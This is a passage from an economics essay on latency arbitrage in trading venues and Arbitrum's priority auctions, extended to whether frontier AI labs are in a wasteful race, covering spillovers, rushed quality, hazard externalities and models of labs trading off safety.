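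A second-price auction depends on a serious runner-up, whose bid sets the price. On 17 and 18 February, whether by chance or design, one anonymous bidder offered 0.00397 ether in every round for about seven hours, just below Kairos's usual bid of 0.004. During its roughly one day in the auctions, it won only 13 rounds but set the price in 1,238.

Resale also had a legitimate attraction, because traders who bought access for a single transaction did not have to guess what a whole minute of trading would be worth. Bidders had to make that guess before the minute began, and they were not very good at it. The rank correlation between the highest bid and the profit made in that minute was 0.45 for Wintermute and 0.34 for Selini, where 1 would mean that higher bids always went with higher profits. Over a whole hour the figure was 0.80, so the firms were better at telling busy periods from quiet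 ones than at picking out the profitable minutes.

Mamageishvili and colleagues found the same two firms trading, with similar profits, while less money went to Arbitrum. More traders should have appeared and total profits should have risen if resale had mainly helped by giving access to whoever could use it best. They concluded that weaker competition was the best explanation, but did not claim that the firms had agreed on anything. They could not see what the two firms paid Kairos, so part of Arbitrum's lost income may have gone to Kairos and part to the traders.

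### From one-minute auctions to fee bidding

Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, tried another change to the auction. Its *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* said that it would recalculate the minimum bid every minute from 27 April 2026. By then Arbitrum was also considering a 2026 proposal to replace Timeboost with a different design, *[Constitutional] AIP*. In the discussion of that proposal, the advisory firm Entropy put the auction's total income at $7.46 million but estimated that annual income had fallen to about $2 million since Kairos took over. Entropy also calculated that 87 percent of trades exploiting price gaps within Arbitrum were bypassing the express lane.

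The replacement collects transactions for 125 milliseconds and processes them in order of the fee offered, highest first, using arrival time only to break ties. The sequencer moves a transaction up the ranking each time it misses a round, at no extra charge, so that ordinary users don't wait indefinitely. Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* records that fee bidding began on 23 September 2026, and the proposal had called for closing the express lane on the same day.

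This resembles a batch auction with almost the same interval, except that traders bid for a place in the queue. However, Capponi and Zhu cite evidence that traders on networks with fee bidding often send duplicates without raising their fees. For some kinds of trade, nobody offers a fee, so everybody ties and the earliest arrival wins. Duplicates may therefore return to Arbitrum, particularly in trades where traders send cheap transactions to find out whether an opportunity exists.

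### Who gets the 9 pence

The remedies differ most in what happens to the 9 pence that a sniper would have taken:

| Remedy | Who gets the 9 pence | Effect on the race | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch auction, about 100 milliseconds | The provider keeps nearly all of it | Shrinks the prize | More liquid laboratory markets; Taiwan's auctions were much slower |
| Delay for everyone | The first to arrive, unless the exchange reprices the offer in time | Mostly leaves the race as it was | No change in laboratory spending with a fixed delay |
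| Delay for orders that take liquidity | The provider, if it cancels within the delay | Shrinks the prize, but can let providers avoid genuine investors | 20% less laboratory spending; better liquidity on Eurex; mixed results in Canada |
| Priority auction | The first in the queue, who pays part of it to the platform | Moves the contest into bidding | Fewer duplicates at first on Arbitrum, then weak bidding and resale |

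In the £9 example, a batch auction or a long enough asymmetric delay would remove the reason for the half-spread of a penny, so investors would save most of the £9. Under a priority auction, the provider would still lose 9 pence at every jump, so the spread would not narrow and investors would still pay £9. If the six firms bid against each other, most of that money would go to the exchange instead of being spent on equipment. Society would gain, but investors would benefit only if the exchange used the money to compensate providers or cut its other fees. If the firms bought through one reseller, as Wintermute and Selini did, they and the reseller would keep most of the money, and the exchange would get little more than its minimum price.

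## Why have most exchanges kept the design that causes the race?

Exchanges write their own rules for processing orders, subject to a regulator's approval, so any of them could try to stop sniping on its own market. Yet the large US exchanges still run continuous limit order books. In their theory of stock exchange competition, subtitled "Will the Market Fix the Market?", Budish and colleagues concluded that it may not, because exchanges earn almost nothing from trading and a good deal from selling speed.

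### What exchanges can charge for

Under US rules, a share can trade on any exchange, wherever the company is listed, and an exchange may not execute a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. Traders' software monitors every exchange and can send an order to any of them, so an exchange that charges more than its rivals loses business. The average fee in 2015 was about $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade, or one cent per 100 shares.

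Each exchange is the only seller of speed on its own market, because renting space beside Nasdaq's computers doesn't help a firm snipe an offer on the New York Stock Exchange. Exchanges don't compete away the income from selling speed by paying people to trade with them, because an exchange that did so would attract firms that traded back and forth just to collect the payment.

Exchanges can't take the whole sniping prize because trading firms can leave an exchange that charges too much. In the model, three exchanges selling to six fast firms can together collect less than 30 percent of it.

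### What an exchange gains by switching

Suppose three exchanges share the trading in the £9 example, with six fast firms. While all three trade continuously, they can together collect up to £2.70 a day for speed, or 90 pence each.

Now one exchange switches to frequent batch auctions. Liquidity providers there no longer need a half-spread of a penny, so the exchange can charge a fee instead. The fee has to stay below the narrowest half-spread at which a provider on the other exchanges could break even, which is about 0.85 pence. This is less than a penny because a fast provider avoids being sniped in one race in six and, with everyone else gone, has no other offers to snipe. The exchange wins all 900 trades and earns about £7.60 a day.

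If a second exchange copies the design, the two undercut each other's fees until neither earns anything, and nobody pays for speed any more.

| | Income of each exchange, per day | Investors pay, per day |
|---|---|---|
| All three trade continuously | Up to £0.90 | £9.00 |
| One runs batch auctions | £7.60 for that exchange, nothing for the others | £7.60 |
| Two or more run batch auctions | Nothing | Nothing |

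The exchanges are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the trading firms, except that here investors gain if cooperation breaks down. Each exchange would like to be the only one to switch designs, but all three are worse off if several do. They also face this choice repeatedly, so the fear that others would copy a switch can keep them all on the current design.

Earning 90 pence a day from speed forever is worth £4,500 today, assuming 250 trading days a year and an interest rate of 5 percent. An exchange that switched would earn £950 if its rivals took six months to copy it, and nothing after that. For switching to be worthwhile, its lead would have to last about two and a half years. An exchange that earned only 9 pence a day from speed would need a lead of about three months, so in the model the exchanges with the least speed income have the most reason to switch.

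New marketplaces usually struggle because buyers and sellers each wait for the other to arrive. Budish and colleagues argue that this wouldn't stop a better stock exchange, since orders go wherever the price is best. But orders can return to rival exchanges just as easily as soon as those rivals copy the design, and nobody can patent the frequent batch auction because it is in the public domain.

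### Why the public would gain more than the exchange

An exchange that switched to a design without the race would profit only until others copied it, while society would save the cost of the race permanently. Most inventors face this problem to some degree. Established exchanges also have a less common reason not to switch. They sell a product whose value depends on the race continuing.

Investors could in theory pay for a better exchange. If it saved them $5 billion a year, ending latency arbitrage in shares would be worth roughly $100 billion today. But latency arbitrage costs any one investor only about half a basis point, too little to make organising worthwhile, while a handful of exchanges and trading firms have a great deal at stake.

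Budish and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could forbid exchanges to copy a rival's new design for a year or two, rather than order them to change. The US drug regulator similarly gives some unpatentable medicines a period without competition. In 2019 the SEC moved slightly in this direction. It invited new designs for rarely traded shares, mentioned batch auctions, and signalled that it might let one exchange be the only exchange to trade such shares.

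The length of the head start comes from a rough calculation in the paper's online appendix, which allows for two obstacles that the model leaves out. American share prices move in whole cents, so a slightly narrower spread often makes no visible difference, and brokers may prefer their usual exchange when prices are equal. On these assumptions, a lone batch-auction exchange would win between 15 and 37 percent of the value traded, depending on its fee, and earn at most about $106 million a year, less than BATS alone earned from data and connections in 2015. The incentive to switch is weaker than the simple model implies, and switching probably makes sense for a large exchange group only on one of its smaller exchanges.

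### What regulators did with actual proposals

| Proposal | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEX, 2015 | 350-microsecond delay for everyone | SEC approved it in June 2016 |
| Chicago Stock Exchange, 2016 | 350-microsecond delay for orders that take liquidity | SEC halted it in October 2017; the exchange withdrew it in July 2018 |
| ICE Futures, 2019 | 3-millisecond delay for orders that take liquidity, in two metals contracts | US futures regulator let it proceed in May 2019 |
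| Cboe EDGA, 2019 | 4-millisecond delay for orders that take liquidity | SEC refused it in February 2020 |
| Cboe BYX, 2020 | Batch auctions of up to 100 milliseconds beside continuous trading | SEC approved it in March 2021 |
| IEX Options, 2025 | 350-microsecond delay, plus automatic repricing for market makers | SEC approved it in September 2025; an appeals court upheld this in May 2026 |

IEX's application drew 477 comment letters, many of them hostile. The New York Stock Exchange compared IEX to the yoghurt shop in *Seinfeld* whose "non-fat" product turned out to be full of fat. The trading firm Hudson River Trading objected that delaying everyone equally was like adding 350 microseconds to every runner's time in the Olympic 100 metres. That analogy is right except for the hidden orders that IEX itself repriced, and the delay's limited effect may help explain why the design was approved.

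Of the four US stock-market proposals before 2021, only the one from the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had less than 1 percent of trading, would have fully protected displayed offers. Larger exchanges and several high-frequency trading firms fought it, mainly arguing that delaying some orders and not others broke the fairness rules in the 1934 law on exchanges. Citadel Securities, one of the biggest of these firms, wrote that the delay would discriminate against those who mainly take liquidity, "such as retail investors". The exchange then proposed protecting only registered liquidity providers who accepted certain obligations. The SEC halted that version, and the exchange dropped the plan after the owner of the New York Stock Exchange bought it.

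### Why Cboe failed and ICE succeeded

Cboe proposed a 4-millisecond delay for its EDGA exchange because microwave links carry signals from Chicago roughly that much faster than cables do. The SEC's *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) gives the reasons for rejecting it. Cboe wanted to delay orders in every stock, including stocks with no related futures contract in Chicago. It had not estimated how much of EDGA's trading followed signals from the futures market, and its charts covered six securities without explaining why it had picked them. The delay would also have protected liquidity providers without giving them any new duty to offer better prices.

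Opponents of the delay included Citadel Securities, associations of investment funds and brokers, and the SEC's own investor advocate. Several feared it would let providers avoid trading with genuine investors. Citadel Securities pointed to Toronto's TSX Alpha, where by its calculation providers cancelled 70 to 80 percent of the shares on offer when a burst of orders used up the shares at the best price, compared with about 30 percent on similar exchanges. Cboe called this analysis fundamentally flawed and cited other Canadian research that found no harm to the market. The SEC set all the Canadian evidence aside because Alpha's delay was shorter and random and the Canadian market was different.

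Cboe argued that only a trial could settle whether investors would benefit. This was reasonable, since an exchange can't supply data on a design it hasn't been allowed to use. But some of the data the SEC wanted, such as the share of trading that followed Chicago, did not depend on a trial. Cboe said it was "extremely disappointed", according to *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020).

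Nine months earlier, a different regulator had allowed a very similar delay. Baker (2019), in *'Flash Boys'-Style Speed Bump Planned for Futures Markets*, reported that ICE Futures wanted it for gold and silver contracts, a market that its rival CME dominated. The futures regulator, the CFTC (2019), first put the rule on hold and asked for comments. FIA PTG (2019), an association of firms that trade with their own money, opposed the rule throughout.

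Two of the five commissioners also opposed the speed bump. Brian Quintenz argued that those who invest in faster technology earn their profits and make the market more efficient, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Flash Boys Speed Bump for Futures Gets Regulator Go-Ahead*. Berkovitz (2019), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz*, called such delays discriminatory and anticompetitive, and said the hope of more liquidity could not justify them.

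The SEC and the CFTC have opposite defaults for new exchange rules. A US stock exchange must persuade the SEC that a new rule complies with the law, so a proposal with weak evidence fails. A futures exchange can certify that its own rule complies, and the rule takes effect unless the CFTC finds otherwise. Berkovitz thought ICE's evidence was inadequate too, but two votes were not enough to block the rule. The CFTC's staff said that its decision not to act set no precedent.

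### The dispute over IEX Options

IEX extended its protection to displayed offers in shares. It uses a formula to detect when prices on other exchanges are about to move, and reprices the offers while incoming orders are still held in the delay. The SEC approved this in 2020, and a federal court upheld the approval in 2022. In January 2025 IEX proposed a similar system for options.

Options providers are especially exposed to sniping, because one company's shares may have hundreds or thousands of options, and a single change in the share price can make the quoted prices of all of them out of date. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks and 1.5 million options. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 percent of trading in options on US shares, challenged the SEC's approval in court, and three competing options exchanges backed the challenge.

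Rosenbaum (2026) wrote the judgment rejecting the challenge in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Citadel had argued that nobody had shown that latency arbitrage existed in options. But five market makers, the firms that specialise in posting offers, had told the SEC that it did. One spent at least $10 million a year merely to reduce its losses, and another had left the business because keeping up cost too much. Citadel offered no evidence to the contrary.

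Citadel also complained that IEX would move a market maker's price only when the old one was about to lose money, not when it was about to become more profitable. Other exchanges would still have to send customers' orders to these one-sided offers. The court accepted the SEC's view that market makers deserved the protection because they must quote prices continuously, and that investors would benefit too, through better offers. IEX expected the system to affect a quote for less than 0.001 percent of the day on average, but up to 0.2 percent for some options.

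The ruling is weaker evidence about economics than about law. The judges had to decide whether the SEC's conclusions were reasonable, not whether they were correct, and they had no results to examine because IEX Options had not yet opened. The SEC accepted letters from firms that stood to gain as evidence for IEX's design, though it had demanded better data from Cboe. But IEX's design was narrower than Cboe's, since it acted only when prices were moving and protected only firms with a duty to quote.

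### Do exchanges resist because they profit?

The pattern of proposals fits the theory fairly well. IEX was a newcomer, the Chicago Stock Exchange was tiny, and ICE was the smaller competitor in metals. Cboe is a large owner with speed income to protect, but it made its proposals for EDGA and BYX, two small exchanges that together with a third had about 15 percent of trading in 2015. Larger exchanges opposed several of the plans, and in June 2019 the leading ones said they would not rush to add delays (Jones, 2019, *Trading exchanges in no hurry to erect 'speed bumps'*). Eurex fits the theory poorly, because it is a major derivatives exchange and was starting its own trial at the time.

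Nobody has tested the theory's prediction that a better exchange would quickly win most of the trading. IEX has about 3 percent of US share trading, but it isn't a full test because its protection depends on watching prices on other exchanges and would disappear if all trading moved to IEX. BYX isn't one either, because it holds auctions only when a trader asks for one, and its displayed offers stay in the continuous market, where snipers can still reach them.

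Another possible explanation is the cost of changing. IEX raised over $100 million before it became an exchange, and the buyers of the Chicago Stock Exchange paid $70 million, by many accounts mostly for its licence. EDGA would have had to remove or alter many order types, and brokers would have had to reprogram the systems that choose where to send orders. These costs matter most to newcomers, which have no speed income to lose from a new design.

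The rules favour continuous trading. The SEC treats a delay of under a millisecond as negligible. EDGA's offers would have lost the legal protection that makes other exchanges respect their prices, because its delay was 4 milliseconds. Offers in a 100-millisecond batch could lose that protection too, and orders would then stop flowing automatically to the better price as they do in the model. The model assumes batches shorter than a millisecond, which might avoid the problem. The Chicago Stock Exchange's delay was also under a millisecond, so the obstacle there was the argument about fairness.

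Exchanges and regulators may also doubt that the new designs work. The evidence from Canada and Taiwan is mixed, and no rule would force liquidity providers to pass on their savings. These doubts apply most strongly to delays that treat traders differently. A frequent batch auction applies the same rules to everyone, so it should avoid the charge of discrimination that defeated the Chicago plan. Yet none of the four US stock-market proposals would have replaced continuous trading with batch auctions. The exchanges' income from speed explains this better than the fairness rules do, although the cost of being first and uncertainty about the result could also explain it.

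## Are AI developers in the same kind of race?

Trading firms overspend on speed under three conditions: an out-of-date offer is worth the same however fast the firms get, even the smallest lead wins all of it, and a message that arrives second is useless to everyone. Frontier AI labs also hurry, and they spend far more than trading firms do, but their situation fits some of these conditions much better than others.

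| Condition | Trading firms | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Does speed enlarge the prize? | No | Yes, it brings new products and lower prices |
| Does a tiny lead decide the winner? | Yes, often 5 to 10 microseconds | Not so far |
| Do racers duplicate each other's spending? | Almost entirely | Partly, and nobody has measured how much |
| Do racers learn from each other's results? | Hardly at all | Yes, within months |
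| Is there a physical limit? | The speed of light | The supply of chips and electricity, which is growing |
| Who bears the harm? | Investors, who pay slightly more to trade | Possibly everyone |

### Faster progress makes the prize bigger

A lab that builds a better model can sell something that customers couldn't buy before, whereas a sniper gets the same 9 pence whether its message takes ten milliseconds or ten microseconds. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 48 percent. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than three months earlier, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

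Some of this growth is business stealing. Google's search revenue grew by 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the first, and investors worried that AI was taking its customers. As with Landsburg's orange grove, business stealing does no net harm if customers gain what the older business loses.

Customers have gained a great deal from falling prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

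*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives lower estimates, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also reports that the cost of running the newest models has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Customers who are satisfied with last year's level of ability therefore pay far less each year, while those who insist on the best model pay more.

Test scores may also overstate what customers get for their money. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in November 2026, including the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, none met the standard it expects of an employee. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that investors may be funding part of the price cut by covering the labs' losses, which would make that part a transfer rather than a gain. This can't be the full explanation, since Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the quarter.

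Even after these deductions, the benefit to customers is much larger than any that economists have found in trading, where the Stockholm upgrade narrowed the spread by 2 percent. This is the best reason to doubt that AI spending is wasteful in the way that a faster cable is. But it doesn't justify all of the haste, because prices would presumably have fallen in a slower contest too, and only the extra fall is a benefit of racing.

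### What a lead is worth

A computer that is 5 percent faster than its rival wins every race, as Mannix pointed out, but a model that is slightly better than its rival wins only slightly more often. The Arena leaderboard asks people which of two models' answers they prefer and gives each model a rating like a chess player's. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings of 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. The chess formula turns a lead of d points into an expected share of wins:

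share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI corresponds to an expected win rate of 53 percent, and its 79-point lead over DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, corresponds to 61 percent.

Leads don't last long either. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Google took the record on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. According to Globaia, a website that uses the same index, the record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

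Being first seems to let a lab charge higher prices for a short time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66 percent in the first quarter, but only 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first lab to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best free models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the leaders by a year or less. A lab that stopped improving its models would therefore soon be competing with products that cost almost nothing.

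Customers can also leave at any time, while Anthropic has promised to pay for huge amounts of computing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Customers' freedom to leave keeps any lab from locking in a lead, but it makes falling behind dangerous, because the bills stay the same when sales drop. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's models had been through a weak period compared with its rivals' before the third quarter, and that the company had struggled against OpenAI, yet its revenue still grew by 45 percent. By contrast, a trading firm with a slightly slower cable would have lost almost every race.

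Labs therefore lose less than traders do by coming second, which weakens the comparison with sniping. But each lead is temporary, so labs have to keep spending to renew it.

### How much of the spending do labs duplicate?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated was 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year have grown since January:

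| | Forecast for 2026 in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

At the third-quarter rate, the four companies spend as much in about two days as all the world's fast traders could win in a year by sniping shares. Some of that spending is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but data centres are the main reason for the increase. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

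The labs' own bills are smaller but growing faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of future computing. Anthropic rents computing from cloud companies, so adding its spending to theirs would count some of it twice.

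Of the 15 microwave networks between Chicago and New Jersey, 14 were redundant. A second AI data centre adds useful capacity if customers want more than the first can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply." But AI developers do duplicate one another's research, because each lab runs its own experiments, keeps many of the results secret and ends up with a model about as good as its rivals'.

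Nobody has published an estimate of how much research the labs repeat, but repeating even a modest fraction would cost a lot. Suppose Anthropic used half of its computing power to make models more capable, and a third of that work repeated what a rival already knew. The repeated work at this one lab would cost about $1.7 billion a quarter, or nearly $7 billion a year, which is more than the whole sniping prize. AI developers may therefore waste a much smaller proportion of their spending than trading firms do, but a much larger amount.

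The companies disagree with some investors about whether the spending will pay off. In *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, Lake (2026) quoted Porat on the danger of investing too little: "By the time you need it, it's too late." Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, had predicted that the boom would end in massive destruction of capital as cheaper Chinese models took market share. Porat replied that it was illogical to doubt the return when customers wanted more computing than Alphabet could supply.

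If Wood is right, investors will lose a lot of money, but the data centres will still be there, as the Spread Networks cable was when Zayo bought it for less than half its reported cost. Overbuilding for demand that never comes is a different kind of waste from racing, and it ends when investors stop paying for it.

Porat's explanation is about customers, while Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed to rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic loosened its safety policy, he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company alone to stop training models while competitors went ahead. A trading firm could give the same reason for keeping its microwave link while its rivals keep theirs.

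### Labs learn from each other

When an AI lab succeeds, its rivals learn at least that what it did is possible, whereas a trader who loses a race to trade on an outdated price learns nothing that makes the market work better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

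This example comes from *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article by two law professors for the website Lawfare. They describe several other ways that knowledge leaks. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built its models, some of which were based on Meta's. Labs can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

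Economists have measured how this kind of learning compares with business stealing in ordinary industries. A firm's research can help firms that work on similar technology and hurt firms that sell similar products. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two effects by using the fact that some American firms are close in technology but not in products, while others are close in products but not in technology. It also uses changes to federal and state tax breaks, which altered research spending for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects.

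They found that firms gained more from each other's ideas than they lost to competition from each other's products, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. In an earlier version, which used data from 1980 to 2001, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2007) also found that the gains outweighed the losses, including in three high-technology industries they examined more closely.

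In an invented example, a lab spends more on research and gains 30, 10 of it by taking customers from rivals. Other firms learn things worth 40 to them. Society gains 30 − 10 + 40 = 60, twice what the lab gains. Loury's argument that patent racers spend too much assumed that the winner's prize equals the invention's whole value to society. Bloom and colleagues' finding suggests that this assumption is usually false and that most firms do too little research.

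This weighs against treating AI research as a wasteful race, but it isn't conclusive. The estimate is an average over many kinds of research, and the last billion dollars a lab spends to release a model a month earlier may be worth far less than that average. The estimate also leaves out harm to people outside the firms, which could arise if a rival that learns how to make a model more useful also learns how to make it more dangerous.

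### Chips and electricity instead of the speed of light

The best microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey were already close to the speed of light in 2012. AI labs face no known limit of this kind. Since September 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering.

The supply of equipment holds the labs back. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the lasting bottlenecks. Companies can ease these limits by building more chip factories and power stations, but not quickly.

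While chips are scarce, some of what AI labs spend on them only determines who gets them. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and labs bid its price up to $40,000. The extra $30,000 goes to the chipmaker, so it is a transfer rather than waste, like an exchange's profit on colocation. These figures are invented and don't show how large the transfer is in practice.

Trading firms were so close to the limit on speed that going faster barely helped the public. AI labs have no such limit and may still have large improvements ahead, so more speed could continue to bring benefits. But the technology also gives them no natural stopping point. Even in trading, the limit only shifted spending to faster hardware.

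### Racing, quality and harm to outsiders

Rushing doesn't lower the quality of an order to buy shares, so the trading evidence can't show how racing affects careful work. Better evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that grades how well each shape fits the experimental data. The first team to publish gets most of the credit.

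Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled a scientist who must decide when to stop improving a result. Another month of work makes the result better but gives a rival time to publish first. She should carry on only while:

gain in quality from another month > chance that a rival publishes first × loss if that happens

Suppose another month of work would add 5 to the value of a scientist's result, and she would lose 40 if a rival finished first. She stops when the chance of losing the race in the coming month passes 12.5 percent. Important proteins attract more rivals, so in the model scientists rush the most important work.

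To test this, Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would get. They then compared structures ranked near the top with those near the bottom. The structures near the top were 60 percent more likely to be part of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

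Adjusting for how difficult each protein was to work on hardly changed the result, so the drop in quality doesn't seem to arise simply because important proteins are harder. Quality also dropped less among federally funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and who cared less about publishing first. In a survey experiment, scientists who believed a project was highly competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

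Other scientists later redid much of the poor work, recovering most of the lost quality. But improving a structure nearly always takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

This happened even though losing the race isn't a disaster for a biologist. An earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams that came second were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. So an AI lab may rush its testing even if it could come second and still have a business.

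A lab can also fix a flawed model that runs on its own servers. But it can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded, or undo the damage a model has done. Repairs limited the harm from racing in biology, so racing could do much more harm in AI if developers respond to competition as the biologists did.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing as a whole played down the danger. London's speed race cost investors only pennies on a £10,000 trade, but the harm from an AI disaster could be many times larger than the winning lab's gain, and most of it would fall on people who had no part in the race.

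The hazard externality is the part of this shared risk that a lab adds by hurrying but does not bear. Suppose that by hurrying, a lab worth $1 trillion adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion, including the whole value of the lab. The expected loss is $10 billion, but only $1 billion of it falls on the lab. If hurrying earns the lab $3 billion, it will hurry, even though the world's expected net loss is $7 billion. No such calculation arises in trading. For AI, the customer benefits described earlier would have to be set against the $7 billion loss.

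### Hurrying is not the same as being in a race

In the trading model, a firm that stops buying speed is worse off whatever its rivals do. This isn't obviously true of AI labs. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that many people can be building AI very fast without that being each one's best selfish move. She compares the labs to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before an enemy gets one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

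The two-firm example from the start shows what she means. Paying 40 for speed left a firm 10 better off whether or not its rival paid. Suppose hurrying also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost the firm 300. Hurrying now loses the firm 15 on average and gains it only 10, so it does better by holding back even if its rival hurries. If the added risk is 1 percentage point, the average loss is only 3, and the firm does better by hurrying. Holding back becomes the better choice once the added risk passes about 3.3 percentage points.

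According to Grace, this matters because people use the supposed race to justify putting others at great risk and to give up on agreements to slow down. If labs are mistaken about their own interests, better information about the danger might persuade some of them to slow down without a rule requiring it. Her argument doesn't show that they are mistaken, because that depends on how likely a disaster is, and labs that think one unlikely are acting sensibly given that belief. It also doesn't remove the hazard externality, because a risk small enough for a lab to accept can still be too large for everyone else.

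Arbel and Tokson give a different reason for denying that there is a race. Writing mainly about the United States and China, they argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They say that knowledge leaks to rivals, users switch models easily, and many care more about price and reliability than about having the smartest model. They conclude that a lead is worth having, but not worth every sacrifice.

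Sniping has no finish line either, since each jump in price starts a new race. A contest that never ends can still be wasteful if each round rewards whoever comes first. Their stronger argument is that the reward is small, and the leaderboards and falling prices support it. Arbel and Tokson also warn that calling the competition a race can help make it one, since each country treats the other's investment as a threat and spends more in response.

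### Could automated research make a small lead decisive?

The main argument on the other side is that AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement or closing the loop. A lab that closes the loop first would use its better models to build still better ones, and rivals might never catch up. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that closing the loop was the core of its plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it.

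How much a lead matters depends on how fast everyone is moving. Suppose two labs follow exactly the same path, with one two months behind. It stays two months behind no matter how steep the path becomes, but those two months are worth more when progress is faster:

| Time for capability to double | Advantage of a lab that is two months ahead |
|---|---|
| One year | 12% more capable |
| One month | 4 times as capable |
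| One week | over 400 times as capable |

Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress could stay at the pace at the bottom of this table for long. Each further gain in a model's performance has tended to need a much larger increase in computing power, and software can't build power stations quickly. If the doubling time went from a month back to a year, the fourfold advantage would shrink to 12 percent once the second lab had followed. They argue that a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

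The first lab would therefore have to use its advantage before the second caught up, for example by taking the second lab's customers or buying the chips that lab needed. It would also have to keep its methods secret. OpenAI revealed the most important fact about o1 by releasing it, but a lab that kept its best model for its own research would reveal less, so the four-month gap between o1 and R1 may be a poor guide to how quickly a rival could follow such a lab.

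The close ratings and frequent changes of leader are good evidence about the market for models so far, but they can't rule out a change of this kind, because the leaderboards rank only the models that labs choose to release. If the change came, the contest would look much more like sniping, where the lead decides everything, but the prize would be far larger and outsiders would face a risk that sniping doesn't pose.

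Trading firms bought faster cables because of the profits they expected, and some lost money on them. Similarly, a lab that expects a two-month lead to become decisive has a reason to hurry now, even if Arbel and Tokson turn out to be right.

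## How much of AI developers' speed comes from competing with each other?

An AI lab may hurry to beat its rivals or to earn income from a better model sooner, and it would still want the income if the competition stopped. Nobody can observe the same labs with and without competition, so researchers have built models of the race and calculated how labs would behave with fewer rivals, a smaller prize or a common rule that limits every competing lab's development speed.

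### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

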